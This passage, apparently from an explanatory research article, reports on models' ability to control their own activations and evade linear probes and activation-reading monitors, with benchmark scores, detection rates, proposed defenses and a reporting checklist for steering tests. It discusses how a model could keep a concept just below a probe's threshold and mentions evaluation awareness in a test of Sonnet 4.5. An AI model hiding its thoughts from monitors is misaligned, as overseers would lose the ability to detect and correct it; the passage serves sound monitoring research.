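| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | 2.4 | 0.55 | 0.175 |
| GLM 4.6V | 106 billion | 16.1 | 0.73 | 0.472 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 billion | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.059 |
| GLM 5.2 | 744 billion | 7.1 | 0.50 | 0.271 |

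Llama 3.1 8B scored highest of the 25 models and GPT-OSS 120B scored lowest, so size does not predict the score. No model could confine a change to one layer, and few could push a concept far below its normal level. A model that lacked both abilities but was perfect on everything else would score about 0.59. Llama's score of 0.538 is therefore close to the maximum without them, and does not mean that it has about half of full control.

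Nobody appears to have trained these models to control their activations. In two Olmo models, whose developers publish versions from different stages of training, the score was between 0.09 and 0.23 early in training and about 0.4 at the end. So the ability seems to develop during ordinary training.

Kowalski and colleagues then tested whether monitors could detect the concept in the model's activations. They set linear probes to raise a false alarm on 1 percent of runs with no instruction. In most of nine models, the probes caught nearly every run where the model was supposed to think about the concept, but only 5 to 21 percent of runs where it was supposed to avoid thinking about it. More elaborate monitors showed the same pattern. One monitor translates activations into written descriptions. In Gemma 3 27B, its descriptions mentioned the concept in 32 percent of the "think" runs and in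 none of 500 "do not think" runs.

These results are weaker evidence of evasion than they may seem. A model doesn't need the concept of bread to copy a sentence about a train. If it isn't thinking about bread, a monitor that finds no bread is correct. To show that a model can hide a thought, researchers would need to give it a task that requires the concept and find that it can still do the task while the monitor detects nothing. Gemma 3 27B could raise an unrelated concept during a harder task, factoring polynomials, without losing accuracy, but that experiment tested whether the model could add a thought, not whether it could hide one it needed.

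The results still matter for monitoring because a model that can set a concept's intensity in small steps could in principle keep it just below a probe's threshold. A reading below the threshold is therefore not enough to show that a direction is inactive. If the reassuring argument relies on a probe as its readout, the premise that the probe recognizes the behavior needs to be checked separately. A low score on the control test doesn't prove safety either, because the researchers didn't fine-tune the models or search for better instructions, and newer models may control their activations in ways the test doesn't detect. On the other hand, deception may be harder to control than a much simpler concept like bread, and the monitors weren't trained to resist evasion.

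The limits of the models' control suggest some defenses. Because control is strongest in the deeper half of the network, probes could also read earlier layers. Models also can't limit a change to chosen types of word, so probes could read the words where the concept is hardest to remove. Kowalski and colleagues recommend measuring this ability in every new generation of models, but not training models against the monitors or the benchmark, since that could hide the ability instead of removing it.

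### What a report of "unreachable" should state

A claim that a behavior is unreachable is only useful if readers can tell what the researchers tried.

| Item | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | Directions, layers and token positions, and whether the edit responds to the model's state | A concept that doesn't respond at one layer may respond at another |
| Size limit | The largest push relative to the length of the stream, and the permitted loss of accuracy or fluency | A tighter limit makes more behaviors unreachable |
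| Prompts | How many, where they came from, and how many turns or tokens each run lasted | A behavior may need a long task or an unusual opening |
| Readout | The exact measurement, its threshold and its error rate on known examples | A classifier or a reader can miss the behavior |
| Search effort | How many edits and strengths, how the researchers chose them, and how often the search finds a behavior known to be present | A search that rarely succeeds says little when it fails |
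| Null comparison | Results with no edit and with random edits of the same size | Disturbance alone may change the readout |

The report should also say whether the behavior is unreachable from every opening or only from some. A model that can produce the behavior but doesn't follow the requested value has a different problem, which Cheng and colleagues treat as a failure of calibration.

In the financial crimes test of Sonnet 4.5, researchers steered against the chosen evaluation-awareness vectors, one at a time and at strengths that kept the text coherent, and detected no misaligned actions on the tested prompts. This result doesn't rule out that some other edit could make the model commit financial crimes. Edits at several layers at once, or vectors built from examples of fraud, might give a different result.
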